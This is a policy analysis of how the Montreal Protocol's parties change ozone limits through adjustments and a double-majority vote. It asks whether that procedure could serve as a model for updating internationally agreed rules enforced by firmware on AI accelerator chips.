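# The Montreal Protocol's double-majority adjustments as a model for changing AI chip rules

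## The ozone treaty, AI chips and the problem of changing shared rules

When many states share a set of rules and the facts behind those rules change quickly, they need to settle who may change the rules and which states the changes bind. Under international law, each state by default decides for itself whether to accept a change. Negotiators draft a new text, and it binds only the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally accept it, usually after domestic approval. No state takes on an obligation it hasn't accepted, but the process often takes years, during which some states are bound by the new rules and others by the old.

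The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an exception because its parties (the states that have joined it) can tighten those limits by a vote that binds every party without new ratification. Since a 1990 amendment, the vote has required two-thirds of the parties voting yes or no, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting.

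AI governance has a similar problem. Some researchers have proposed AI chips that would enforce internationally agreed limits on what their owners do with them. The limits would need frequent revision, and some states own far more of the chips than others. The Montreal Protocol's double-majority rule, which balances two unequal groups, looks like a natural model. Whether it would suit chips depends partly on what the treaty and the chip rules each limit, and how.

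### What the Montreal Protocol limits

Ozone, a form of oxygen, makes up a thin layer in the upper atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, break it down. Industry liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use in refrigerators, foams and solvents. The same stability lets them drift upward intact until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs have the same effect wherever on Earth they escape, so a country that gives them up on its own pays the whole cost of doing so while other countries' emissions continue to destroy the ozone that protects it.

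The Protocol limits supply. Each party accepts ceilings on its production of a listed chemical and on its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. This definition counts a gas as consumed even though a refrigerator may hold it for twenty years before leaking any. A government can count what leaves a few chemical plants and what crosses its border, but it can't meter the leaks from every refrigerator.

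In 1987 the negotiators agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s. Article 5 of the Protocol gave ten more years to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person per year, which are therefore called "Article 5 parties". One reason for the delay was fairness, since richer countries had released nearly all of the CFCs already in the air and poorer ones were only beginning to buy refrigerators. Another was that the treaty could not have worked for long without the largest developing countries. A country of a billion people consuming at the 0.3-kilogram ceiling would use 300,000 tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of what the world made in the mid-1980s. China and India still stayed out at first. They joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay for poorer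 ones to switch to substitutes.

By the time the treaty took effect, on 1 January 1989, its limits already looked too weak. Scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers were still flying instruments through it to find the cause when the negotiators finished in September 1987. The cause was chlorine from CFCs and similar chemicals. In March 1988 a panel that NASA had organised reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. A 50% cut would only slow the build-up of chlorine. The main CFCs last for roughly 50 to 100 years in the air, so even half the emissions would add them faster than the atmosphere removed them.

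The parties tightened the limits more than once. Every country has now joined, the parties have cut close to a hundred chemicals by nearly 100%, and the ozone layer is on course to recover by about 2066.

### Rules that run on the chip

An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H200, is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Governments can count advanced accelerators because, like CFCs in the 1980s, they come from a small number of factories. This is a large part of their appeal to anyone who wants to limit risky AI development. Firmware is the basic software inside a device that controls how its hardware behaves. The maker can replace it after the sale, as when a router or printer updates itself.

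Together these make it possible, in theory, for a chip to enforce a rule on its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA, describes what this would take. Each accelerator would sit, with all its memory, in a tamper-proof enclosure next to a "guarantee processor". Everything going into or out of the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could then sign statements about the accelerator's work for outsiders to check. For example, it could confirm that a model took less than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. Trying to open the enclosure would set off a mechanism that wipes the secret signing key and, if the designers choose, destroys the chip.

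The hardware described so far only verifies. Enforcement is optional. The firmware could also hold a ruleset, and the guarantee processor would block work that broke it. Petrie and colleagues suggest a range of possible rules, including a cap on the total computing used to train a model. Chips might stop working outside an approved location or without a current licence. A large training run might have to include safety tests along the way, or wait for several governments to approve it.

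A cap that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year will do so badly in a few years, once developers can train equally capable models with fewer operations. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor would have to install new firmware at regular, adjustable intervals, such as every three months, and would stop the accelerator from running if it didn't get the update. The ozone treaty has no mechanism this direct. A government that accepts a lower CFC limit still has to put it into domestic law and enforce it on its own companies, while a new chip rule would reach every covered chip with the next firmware update.

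Petrie and colleagues suggest that "some key states, or some large majority of all participating states" would have to sign the update. If every key state must sign, each of them has a veto and the remaining states have no say. Under the large-majority option, the state with the most chips could be bound by rules it voted against.

The study's proposal favours the major powers. Its authors acknowledge that governments could abuse worldwide control over computing, and their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that none of them can use the rules for its own political ends. This protects major states from one another but does less for a small state that all of them want to restrict. In return, the small state gets promises that the major powers could not easily break, because their own chips enforce them. But a major power that can manufacture chips could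 slowly abandon those promises by going back to making chips without the guarantee processor, which a state that buys its chips abroad could not do.

Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theoretic model in which the major powers would stay in the agreement if a state that broke away had at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, racing carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning was less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power. At those limits the choice is close to a tie. If staying in the agreement has a value of 1, and defeat and catastrophe have a value of 0, breaking away is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so the result is only an illustration, but it suggests why the method of changing the rules matters so much. Each change that a powerful state dislikes lowers the value of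 staying below 1, and with margins this thin, a small drop could make breaking away the better choice.

The technology is also not ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect very secure enclosures and sophisticated checks to take several years to develop. Even then, the chips could govern only the most compute-intensive work. They could not distinguish a user who looks for a security flaw to fix it from one who wants to exploit it, because both may run the same computation.

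### Who sets the rules for chips at the end of 2026

No treaty governs AI chips. National governments make the rules, mostly through export controls. Companies have added voluntary commitments, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but these cover how companies handle their models, not chips.

The latest American rule came into force on 19 November 2026, three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, filed it. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by remotely using advanced chips in data centres in third countries. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know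 that it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. About 760 H200 chips would reach that threshold. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

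None of those five countries had a vote on the rule, though their governments and companies may send in comments until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. A state that needs nobody's agreement can act fast and reverse itself just as easily. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule rescinds most of it. Petrie and colleagues had cited the scheme's security requirements for foreign data centres as one source of demand for hardware like theirs, so its end probably reduces that demand.

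China is extending its own export controls, which, like Washington's, rest on domestic law. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, and exporters had to start registering certain transfers that day, a month before the public consultation closed, as reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Most of the attention went to AI models, but the draft would also restrict exports of the technology for designing 2.5D and 3D AI chips, which pack several pieces of silicon side by side or on top of one another, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ministry called the revision a regular part of managing technology trade and said China had revised the same catalogue several times since 2001.

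In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent also described a US decision on chips, under which the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and only with a licence. In Shenzhen, Trump also warned that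 regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

There are no shared rules for AI chips yet, so a shared procedure for changing them is a long way off. The question is therefore partly factual and partly hypothetical. The factual part is how the ozone procedure works: which limits the parties can change by vote, how they count the votes, how often they have needed to vote, and what happens to a state that objects. The hypothetical part is whether states, if they one day agree on rules for accelerators, could legitimately change those rules in the same way when some of them have many chips and others have few.

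## What an adjustment is and how it binds without ratification

An adjustment is a change to the Protocol's existing limits that the parties make under Article 2(9). It needs no new ratification because every state accepted that article when it joined. The Protocol doesn't allow reservations, so a state can't join while exempting itself from the article.

Parties can use adjustments only to change the size and timing of limits on chemicals that the Protocol already controls, and to revise the ratings in its annexes. These ratings express how much ozone a tonne of each chemical destroys or how strongly it warms the climate. A party calculates its consumption of a group of chemicals by multiplying the tonnes of each by its rating and adding up the results, so revising a rating changes the total.

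### From assessment to binding limit

The procedure starts with panels of experts, who report to the parties at least every four years on the ozone layer, the effects of ultraviolet light, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. The current Protocol, printed in *The Ozone Treaties* with its parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention, requires the parties to base adjustments on these assessments. This condition is fairly loose, because the panels don't have to recommend a particular cut and no court automatically reviews whether the parties followed the evidence. If two states can't settle a dispute about the treaty by negotiation, it goes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted that route. Otherwise it normally goes to a conciliation commission, which can only make recommendations.

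The treaty's secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Governments therefore have time to consult their industries, but they don't necessarily see the final numbers, because delegates can still rewrite the proposal. In London in 1990 they adopted amended versions of drafts from a working group that had met immediately beforehand, according to the official record, UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)

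At the meeting, the parties must first seek consensus, which means that no party formally objects and the text is adopted without a vote. They may vote only as a last resort, after exhausting "all efforts" at consensus, and the adjustment then needs the double majority to pass. Article 2(9) contains no test for when those efforts are exhausted.

The UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary (the keeper of its official records), then notifies all parties. The adjustment takes effect six months after that notice unless the parties have chosen another date. The depositary's notice, United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), records that they did so in 1995. Most of that year's adjustments took effect on 5 August 1996, but a new rating for methyl bromide, a pesticide, did not take effect until 1 January 1997.

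The depositary is supposed to send the notice "forthwith". It took six weeks after the 2018 meeting in Quito, according to the dates in United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). Adjustments normally take effect six months after the notice, and United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* says those adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect on 22 September 1993, so that notice must have taken about four months. Since parties also get six months' warning before the meeting, a new limit takes over a year to go from formal proposal to legal force. That is quick for a treaty, but slow compared with the firmware updates every three months that Petrie and colleagues suggested for chips.

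A party that dislikes an adjustment can't opt out of it, but it can leave the Protocol altogether. Under a clause in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), it can give notice only once four years have passed since it took on the first CFC limit, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. Even a party that gave notice on the day the depositary announced an adjustment would normally have to comply with the new limit for six months.

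### London, June 1990

On 29 June 1990, the second meeting of the parties, in London, adopted by consensus both a set of adjustments and an amendment.

The adjustments replaced the original timetable for CFCs. The US Marine Mammal Commission's treaty collection includes the text as *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and UNEP's *Article 2* gives the 1987 wording. The table compares the limits for non-Article 5 parties, as a share of each party's 1986 consumption. Article 5 parties had their usual ten extra years to comply.

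| Period | 1987 limit | Limit after London |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 to June 1993 | 100% | 100% |
| July 1993 to December 1994 | 80% | 100% |
| 1995 and 1996 | 80% | 50% |
| January 1997 to June 1998 | 80% | 15% |
| July 1998 to December 1999 | 50% | 15% |
| From 2000 | 50% | 0% |

The same adjustments cut halons, which firefighters used in extinguishers, to 50% in 1995 and to zero in 2000, with exceptions for essential uses.

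Many developed countries wanted to end CFCs by 1997 but accepted a slower timetable to reach consensus. The European Commission's representative said it had done so reluctantly. A group of governments then declared that they would stop by 1997 anyway. The Protocol allowed this because its limits are ceilings, and any party may go further. The meeting also agreed to review the timetable in 1992.

The amendment added ten more CFCs to the Protocol, along with carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, both used as solvents. It also set up the Multilateral Fund and introduced the double majority. It was due to take effect on 1 January 1992 if at least twenty parties had ratified it by then. Canada accepted it within a week and New Zealand in October, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), but fewer than twenty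 parties had ratified it by the deadline.

The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the London meeting. The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, more than 25 months after the meeting. It came into force on the ninetieth day after the twentieth ratification, which must therefore have arrived in mid-May 1992. Roughly 60 states were parties at the time of the meeting. Even once in force, the amendment bound only the states that had ratified it.

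The UN's handbook replaced the old text with the Copenhagen adjustments, since the old limits no longer applied to anyone. It printed the London Amendment alongside the 1987 wording because only some parties had accepted the amendment.

### Where the power to adjust stops

An amendment is easier to adopt than an adjustment. If consensus fails, an amendment needs a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, with no separate majority in each group. The parties can accept this lower threshold because a state that votes no can decline to ratify.

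The choice between the two procedures depends on whether the Protocol already controls the chemical, regardless of how much harm the chemical does. Carbon tetrachloride destroys slightly more ozone per tonne than the main CFCs, with a rating of 1.1 against their 1.0. Yet the London meeting could bind every party to end CFCs by 2000, but couldn't bind any party on carbon tetrachloride without that party's ratification.

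Even when a substance is listed, the parties can't always limit it by adjustment. The London Amendment listed hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder substitutes for CFCs, as "transitional substances", which meant that parties had to report data on them but faced no limits. The parties needed a further amendment, in Copenhagen in 1992, to control HCFCs. After that they could use adjustments. For example, the HCFC ceiling included an allowance equal to 3.1% of a party's 1989 CFC consumption, which the parties cut to 2.8% in 1995.

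The 1987 text was less clear about new chemicals. Under one sentence in Article 2(10), a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it, which on its own looks like a way around ratification. But the same paragraph required the parties to follow the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure, which requires ratification. The London Amendment deleted the sentence about the two-thirds vote.

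Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, are the most important test of the boundary between adjustments and amendments. Companies adopted them to replace CFCs and HCFCs because they don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Protocol didn't control HFCs, so there was no limit to adjust, and the parties needed an amendment. They adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, and it took effect on 1 January 2019. By November 2018, 60 parties had ratified it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018), while all 197 had ratified the Protocol and its earlier amendments.

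The Kigali Amendment set a timetable for limiting HFCs and made it adjustable. From 2019, most richer countries may consume no more than 90% of their baseline, falling to 15% from 2036. The main timetable for developing countries starts with a freeze in 2024 and falls to 20% from 2045. *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (Canada Treaty Series, 2019) makes the developing countries' schedules subject to adjustment under Article 2(9) and adds HFCs to the chemicals that the article covers. States that ratify Kigali therefore accept both the present HFC limits and future changes to them. Adjustments to those limits don't affect other states because they have no HFC limits to change.

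A state that stays out of an amendment can lose trade, however. The Protocol treats a state that hasn't accepted the limits on a chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical. Within a year of the London Amendment taking effect, parties had to ban imports of the newly controlled chemicals from such states.

Most decisions the parties make at their meetings are neither adjustments nor amendments. In Quito they adopted 21 decisions, one of which contained adjustments. Others approved the budget, revised the forms for reporting data and dealt with exemptions for methyl bromide. Ordinary decisions don't change the limits, but some settle matters that the treaty text leaves open. The London adjustments cut the limit on halons to zero except for uses that the parties agreed were essential, which they were to identify in a later decision. An ordinary decision can therefore allow a party to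 exceed a limit of zero without an adjustment. If an ordinary decision doesn't rest on a specific power in the treaty, the case for treating it as binding is much weaker.

### Can an adjustment loosen a limit?

Article 2(9) seems to permit adjustments that relax the controls. It covers "further adjustments and reductions" of production or consumption, and the word "adjustments" would add nothing if every adjustment had to be a reduction. However, the preamble gives the ultimate objective as eliminating emissions of ozone-depleting substances, which would count against any large or permanent relaxation.

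The 1987 text also let the parties call off the 50% CFC cut planned for 1998. Two-thirds of the parties voting had to agree, and they had to represent at least two-thirds of total consumption. An adjustment at that time required the same two-thirds of parties but only half of consumption. Perhaps the negotiators thought Article 2(9) couldn't be used to loosen limits, so they needed a separate clause. Or perhaps they thought it could, and wanted to make this cut harder to undo. The London adjustments replaced the paragraph containing the clause. Article 2(9) sets no higher bar for loosening limits than for tightening them.

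In practice, the parties have loosened limits, though only slightly. The London adjustments did not loosen the yearly limit, even though they let parties consume up to 150% of their 1986 level between July 1991 and December 1992. That period was eighteen months long, so the yearly rate was still 100%. The parties were only moving from control periods that began in July to ones that followed the calendar year.

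The London timetable did loosen the limits for eighteen months. The original Protocol required a 20% cut from July 1993, but the new timetable dropped it and kept the limit at 100% of 1986 consumption until the end of 1994. Over that period, a party could consume an extra 30% of its 1986 consumption (20% × 1.5 years). In 1995 the new limit was 30 percentage points below the old one, so by the end of that year the two timetables allowed the same cumulative total, and from then on London's was stricter. The parties accepted a slightly weaker start in exchange for a complete phase-out. In 1992 they brought the next cut forward to January 1994, so the looser limit applied only in the second half of 1993.

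Lowering methyl bromide's rating from 0.7 to 0.6 did not change the tonnage allowed, though it might also look like a relaxation. Each party's limit was a percentage of its own past consumption, methyl bromide was the only chemical in its group, and the new rating applied to both past and current consumption.

The clearest case is the Quito adjustments of 2018, which allowed uses of HCFCs that the previous text would have prohibited. Richer countries had to cut HCFC consumption to zero in 2020, apart from a 0.5% allowance for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties kept the allowance at 0.5% but extended it to servicing fire protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns with medical aerosols, all of which involve tiny quantities. They also gave themselves the power to permit further essential uses, and made matching changes for developing countries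 from 2030. UNEP's *Decision XXX/2* cites a finding by the Protocol's technology and economics panel that laboratories would still need HCFCs after 2020.

### Treaties that let a state opt out

Under many other treaties, a technical update binds every state except those that object in time, which can keep the old rules.

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, or SOLAS, works this way for most of its technical rules, such as those on lifeboats and fire protection. Two-thirds of the governments voting can adopt a change. It then takes effect after a set period unless the governments that object make up more than a third of the members or have merchant fleets totalling at least half of the world's tonnage. If the objectors fall short of both thresholds, the change takes effect for everyone but them. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) reports that by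 2021 governments had amended the convention 58 times and its associated codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times.

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, has a similar rule for its lists of protected animals and plants. A two-thirds vote can add a species to the main lists, and the listing takes effect 90 days after the meeting. Any party can enter a reservation within those 90 days, and the others then treat it as a non-party for trade in that species. Japan, Norway and Iceland have used reservations for certain whales.

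The ozone treaties contain an opt-out procedure too. Under the Vienna Convention, a new annex on scientific, technical or administrative matters binds each party that doesn't object within six months. The parties used this procedure for lists of CFC-containing products that they would refuse to import from non-parties. A party could opt out of these lists, but not of an adjustment to the CFC limits.

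Opt-outs make it easier to agree on a change, but they can leave members with different obligations. By Bélanger and Morin's count, Australia had accepted none of the 20 chemicals that parties had added to the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, India eight and China eleven. For CFCs, opt-outs would have been a serious weakness, because a large producer that used one could have undone much of what the others achieved.

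Bélanger and Morin surveyed 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half contained rules for amendments, with 491 procedures in total. In 34% of the procedures, any single state could block a change for everyone. In another 20%, any state could block the adoption of a change, but once it was adopted, a state that failed to accept it could not hold up the rest. The largest group, 39%, let a majority adopt a change but allowed each state to stay out of it.

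Only 6% of the procedures let a majority change a treaty without letting a dissenting state stay in on the old terms. Some of these expel a state that refuses to accept the change. Sixteen procedures, about 3% of the total, could bind a state that wanted to stay in the treaty but had not consented to the change. Most covered minor matters or states with little at stake. A few allowed majorities to impose important changes, but the members of those treaties had never amended them. By these definitions, Article 2(9) is one of the rare procedures that can bind an objector, and its parties have used it repeatedly to change important limits.

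The survey also suggests why such clauses are rare. Procedures that gave every state a veto were more common in treaties where one member's economy was much larger than the others', and in treaties that included the United States or Russia. Bélanger and Morin infer that powerful states don't want to accept changes they can't block. However, procedures with no opt-out also tended to appear in treaties with unequal members. Bélanger and Morin suggest that a powerful state may tolerate such a rule because its threat to leave carries more weight. The United States and the Soviet Union had both accepted Article 2(9) by 1990, but under the original voting rule, which gave large consumers of CFCs more influence than they have today.

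## How the double majority counts votes

The parties have never voted on an adjustment. The voting rule probably still affects what they agree to by consensus, because any delegate can work out who would win a vote if the talks failed.

Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced the consumption test with the two group majorities. The two-thirds test remained, so the double majority has three tests in all.

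UNEP's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Conference of the Parties* exclude abstentions from all three counts. A tie is not a majority, so a group blocks an adjustment if at least half of the votes its members cast are against it.

### Who gained when the consumption test went

The consumption test gave states power in proportion to their use of the chemicals the treaty was meant to reduce. According to UNEP's record, its head, Mostafa Tolba, told the London meeting that the treaty's then 60 parties accounted for over 90% of the world's production and consumption. The states still outside the treaty, including China and India, therefore consumed less than a tenth of the total. If they had all joined under the 1987 rule, they would have had many votes in the two-thirds test but little weight in the consumption test.

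The 54 parties represented in London show the effect of the change. About 30 were industrialised, including the Soviet Union and its allies, and about 24 were developing. This count treats Malta, Singapore and South Africa as developing, which is debatable. The European Economic Community, one of the 30, could vote only in place of its members, so there were 53 votes, about 29 industrialised and 24 developing. A two-thirds majority was therefore 36.

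Under the 1987 rule, the 29 industrialised parties could have passed an adjustment with the support of only seven developing countries, because they easily met the consumption test on their own. The 1990 rule would have required thirteen, so developing countries as a group clearly gained.

Small industrialised states gained too, because the new rule gives Luxembourg's vote the same weight as that of the United States. If all 24 developing countries and the 15 industrialised parties that consumed least had voted yes, their 39 votes would have satisfied the new rule. They would almost certainly have failed the old one, because the no voters would have included the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the largest economies in Western Europe, which together consumed well over half of the total.

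The largest consumers lost the most in 1990, but they gave up an advantage that would have disappeared anyway. Richer parties had to phase out each chemical first, so their share of consumption was going to fall towards zero while developing countries (the Article 5 parties) were still using their extra years. This has happened with HCFCs. EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, put the Article 5 parties' latest annual HCFC consumption at 12,857 tonnes, weighted by how much ozone the chemicals destroy. Richer parties are now allowed almost none. Under the 1987 rule, Article 5 parties would have enough votes and consumption to pass an HCFC adjustment without any richer state, and a developing country that used more than half of the total would have a veto. Whether or not the negotiators foresaw this, requiring a majority in each group ended up protecting the richer parties.

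### Why the parties changed the rule before India and China joined

Tolba told the London meeting that a hundred members of the United Nations had still not joined the Protocol, and that two of them held over a third of the world's people. Those two were China and India, which both expected to use far more refrigerators, and therefore far more CFCs, in the coming decades.

Article 2(9) made joining riskier for a developing country with low consumption, because the other parties could later vote through stricter limits. Under the 1987 rule, its low consumption would have given it little weight in those votes just when they could restrict its growth the most. A separate majority for developing countries reduced this risk, but the other developing countries could still outvote India or China.

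This is probably why the parties changed the rule, though the evidence is mostly indirect. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher 1992) links the new voting procedures to the treaty's greater concern for developing countries with low consumption. Gallagher, a lawyer, advised the Australian youth delegation at the London meeting. The official summary of the general debate describes arguments about deadlines, money and access to technology, but does not mention the voting rule.

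After the meeting adopted the amendment, India's representative said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries. She said the new text met many of their concerns and that she would recommend that her government sign it. China's representative spoke of "useful progress" and said he would recommend that his government ratify the amended text. Neither representative singled out the voting rule in the recorded statements.

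Money was probably the stronger attraction. The parties gave the new Multilateral Fund $160 million for its first three years and could raise this to $240 million if more states joined. Gallagher concludes from the negotiations that the extra money depended on China and India. China's accession in June 1991 added $40 million. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

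The amendment also applied the double majority to decisions about the fund and to cases in which a developing country reports that it can't meet its limits because the promised money or technology hasn't arrived. As a result, neither group can set conditions on the donors' money or allocate it without the other's support. The parties also gave each group seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee.

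### Two voting rules at once

The new rule took effect with the rest of the London Amendment in August 1992, so the parties adopted the London adjustments while the old rule was still in force. The Dutch government's treaty database lists the date the amendment took effect for each party.

The parties next met in Copenhagen from 23 to 25 November, according to the United Nations. By then the amendment bound 31 parties, counting the European Economic Community. It had bound China from the day it took effect and India from 17 September. Brazil, Egypt and Nigeria were parties to the Protocol before the London meeting, but the amendment did not bind Brazil until 30 December 1992, Egypt until April 1993 or Nigeria until December 2001.

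Adjustments bind every party, but the amendment that changed how the parties vote on them at first bound only some. In November 1992, Brazil had agreed to obey adjustments that passed the 1987 tests, while China had agreed to obey those that passed the 1990 tests. An adjustment backed by the large consumers but only a minority of developing countries might have been valid for Brazil and invalid for China.

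The meeting had two plausible options. It could have required a contested adjustment to pass both sets of tests, so that no party could say it had never agreed to the procedure. Or it could have used only the amended text's voting rule, on the grounds that a single meeting can't sensibly count the same vote in two ways. The second option is simpler, but it would have bound states through a procedure they had not yet accepted. On a related question, Gallagher presumed that only states that had ratified the amendment would count as the "parties" in charge of the Multilateral Fund. That answer suits the fund better than it suits adjustments, which are also supposed to bind states that haven't ratified the amendment.

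The parties adopted the Copenhagen adjustments by consensus, so they never had to choose. The question hardly matters today because 197 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the London Amendment by July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The exception appears to be the State of Palestine, which is missing from the Dutch list. It became a party to the Protocol in June 2019, according to its statement in UNEP's *Ratification declaration notes*. Any future treaty whose members change their voting rule by amendment could face the same difficulty, and for longer if ratification is slow.

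### The numbers today

Of the 198 parties, about 148 are Article 5 parties and 50 are not. One of the 50 is the European Union, which has no extra vote. On matters within its powers, it can cast as many votes as it has member states in the treaty, but only if those states don't vote themselves. The parties can therefore cast at most 197 votes, about 148 from Article 5 parties and 49 from the others. The table shows what happens if every party votes.

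| Test | Votes cast | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all parties | 197 | 132 | 66 |
| Majority of Article 5 parties | 148 | 75 | 74 |
| Majority of non-Article 5 parties | 49 | 25 | 25 |

EIA counted 147 Article 5 parties in December 2025. If that count is right and the remaining party belongs to the other group, these figures change by at most one.

An adjustment has to pass all three tests, so 75 Article 5 votes and 25 non-Article 5 votes are not enough, because they total 100 and the adjustment needs 132. With only 25 non-Article 5 votes, it needs 107 Article 5 votes, and with all 49 it needs 83.

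Non-Article 5 parties, the smaller group, can block an adjustment much more easily. Twenty-five of them, with under 13% of the votes, can stop an adjustment that the other 172 parties support. Article 5 parties acting alone need 66 no votes to do the same.

All 27 members of the European Union are non-Article 5 parties, which gives them a majority of that group's 49 votes. If they vote together, they can decide the group's vote and block any adjustment. The other 22 parties, including the United States, Japan, Russia and Britain, cannot block an adjustment by themselves when every party votes. At the 1990 London meeting, the European Economic Community had 12 of the 29 industrialised votes, short of a majority. The Union gained its majority by admitting new members, without any change to the Protocol.

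### When a group's own majority adds nothing

In the table, Article 5 parties need 74 no votes to deny an adjustment a majority within their group, but 66 no votes defeat it in the overall count. If every party votes, the Article 5 majority requirement can therefore never decide the outcome.

This follows from the relative size of the groups. Say that the larger group casts *a* votes and the smaller group casts *b*. A proposal with two-thirds support can have at most (*a* + *b*)/3 votes against it. For it to lack a majority in the larger group, at least *a*/2 of that group's members must vote no. Both can be true only if

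*a*/2 ≤ (*a* + *b*)/3, which simplifies to *a* ≤ 2*b*.

If the larger group casts more than twice as many votes as the smaller one, any proposal that passes the overall two-thirds test also has a majority in the larger group. Even if every no vote came from that group, most of its members would still have voted yes. Article 5 parties have about three times as many votes as the others, well above this threshold.

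Without the separate majorities, 132 of the 148 Article 5 parties could pass an adjustment against the wishes of all 49 other parties. Raising the overall threshold would hardly help. Even at three-quarters, an adjustment would need 148 of the 197 votes, which the Article 5 parties could supply on their own.

At the London meeting, neither the 29 industrialised parties nor the 24 developing countries had two-thirds of the votes, so requiring a majority in each group could have changed an outcome. Under a two-thirds rule alone, the industrialised parties could have won with the support of seven developing countries, and the developing countries could have won with the support of twelve industrialised ones. The new rule raised those numbers to thirteen and fifteen. The parties had adopted it partly to reassure developing countries, but dozens more of those countries later joined, and the rule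 now mainly protects richer ones, at least when turnout is high.

The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If a proposal needs a share *t* of all votes, requiring a separate majority within a group is redundant once the group casts more than 2(1 − *t*) of the votes. This cutoff falls as the threshold rises, from 80% of the votes at a 60% threshold to 50% at a 75% threshold.

### How abstentions change the result

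These calculations depend on the votes parties cast. Article 5 parties lose their automatic majority when they cast no more than twice as many votes as the other group. If all 49 non-Article 5 parties vote, this happens once 50 of the 148 Article 5 parties abstain or stay away.

For example, suppose all 49 non-Article 5 parties vote for a proposal, while 100 of the 148 developing countries (the Article 5 parties) are unsure and abstain. The other 48 vote, which makes 97 votes in total, and two-thirds of that is 65. The non-Article 5 parties would need only 16 Article 5 votes to reach 65, but the separate majority among Article 5 parties raises the requirement to 25. The rule protects Article 5 parties only a little in this case, because 25 of them would be enough to bind all 148.

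Abstaining is even riskier in the smaller group. Suppose every Article 5 party votes yes, and 40 of the other 49 parties dislike the proposal but abstain to avoid a quarrel. If five of the remaining nine vote yes, the adjustment passes and binds all 49, including the 40 that could have stopped it by voting no.

The rules set no minimum number of yes votes, but a meeting can take decisions only when two-thirds of the parties, currently 132, are present. Parties that attend but abstain count towards this figure.

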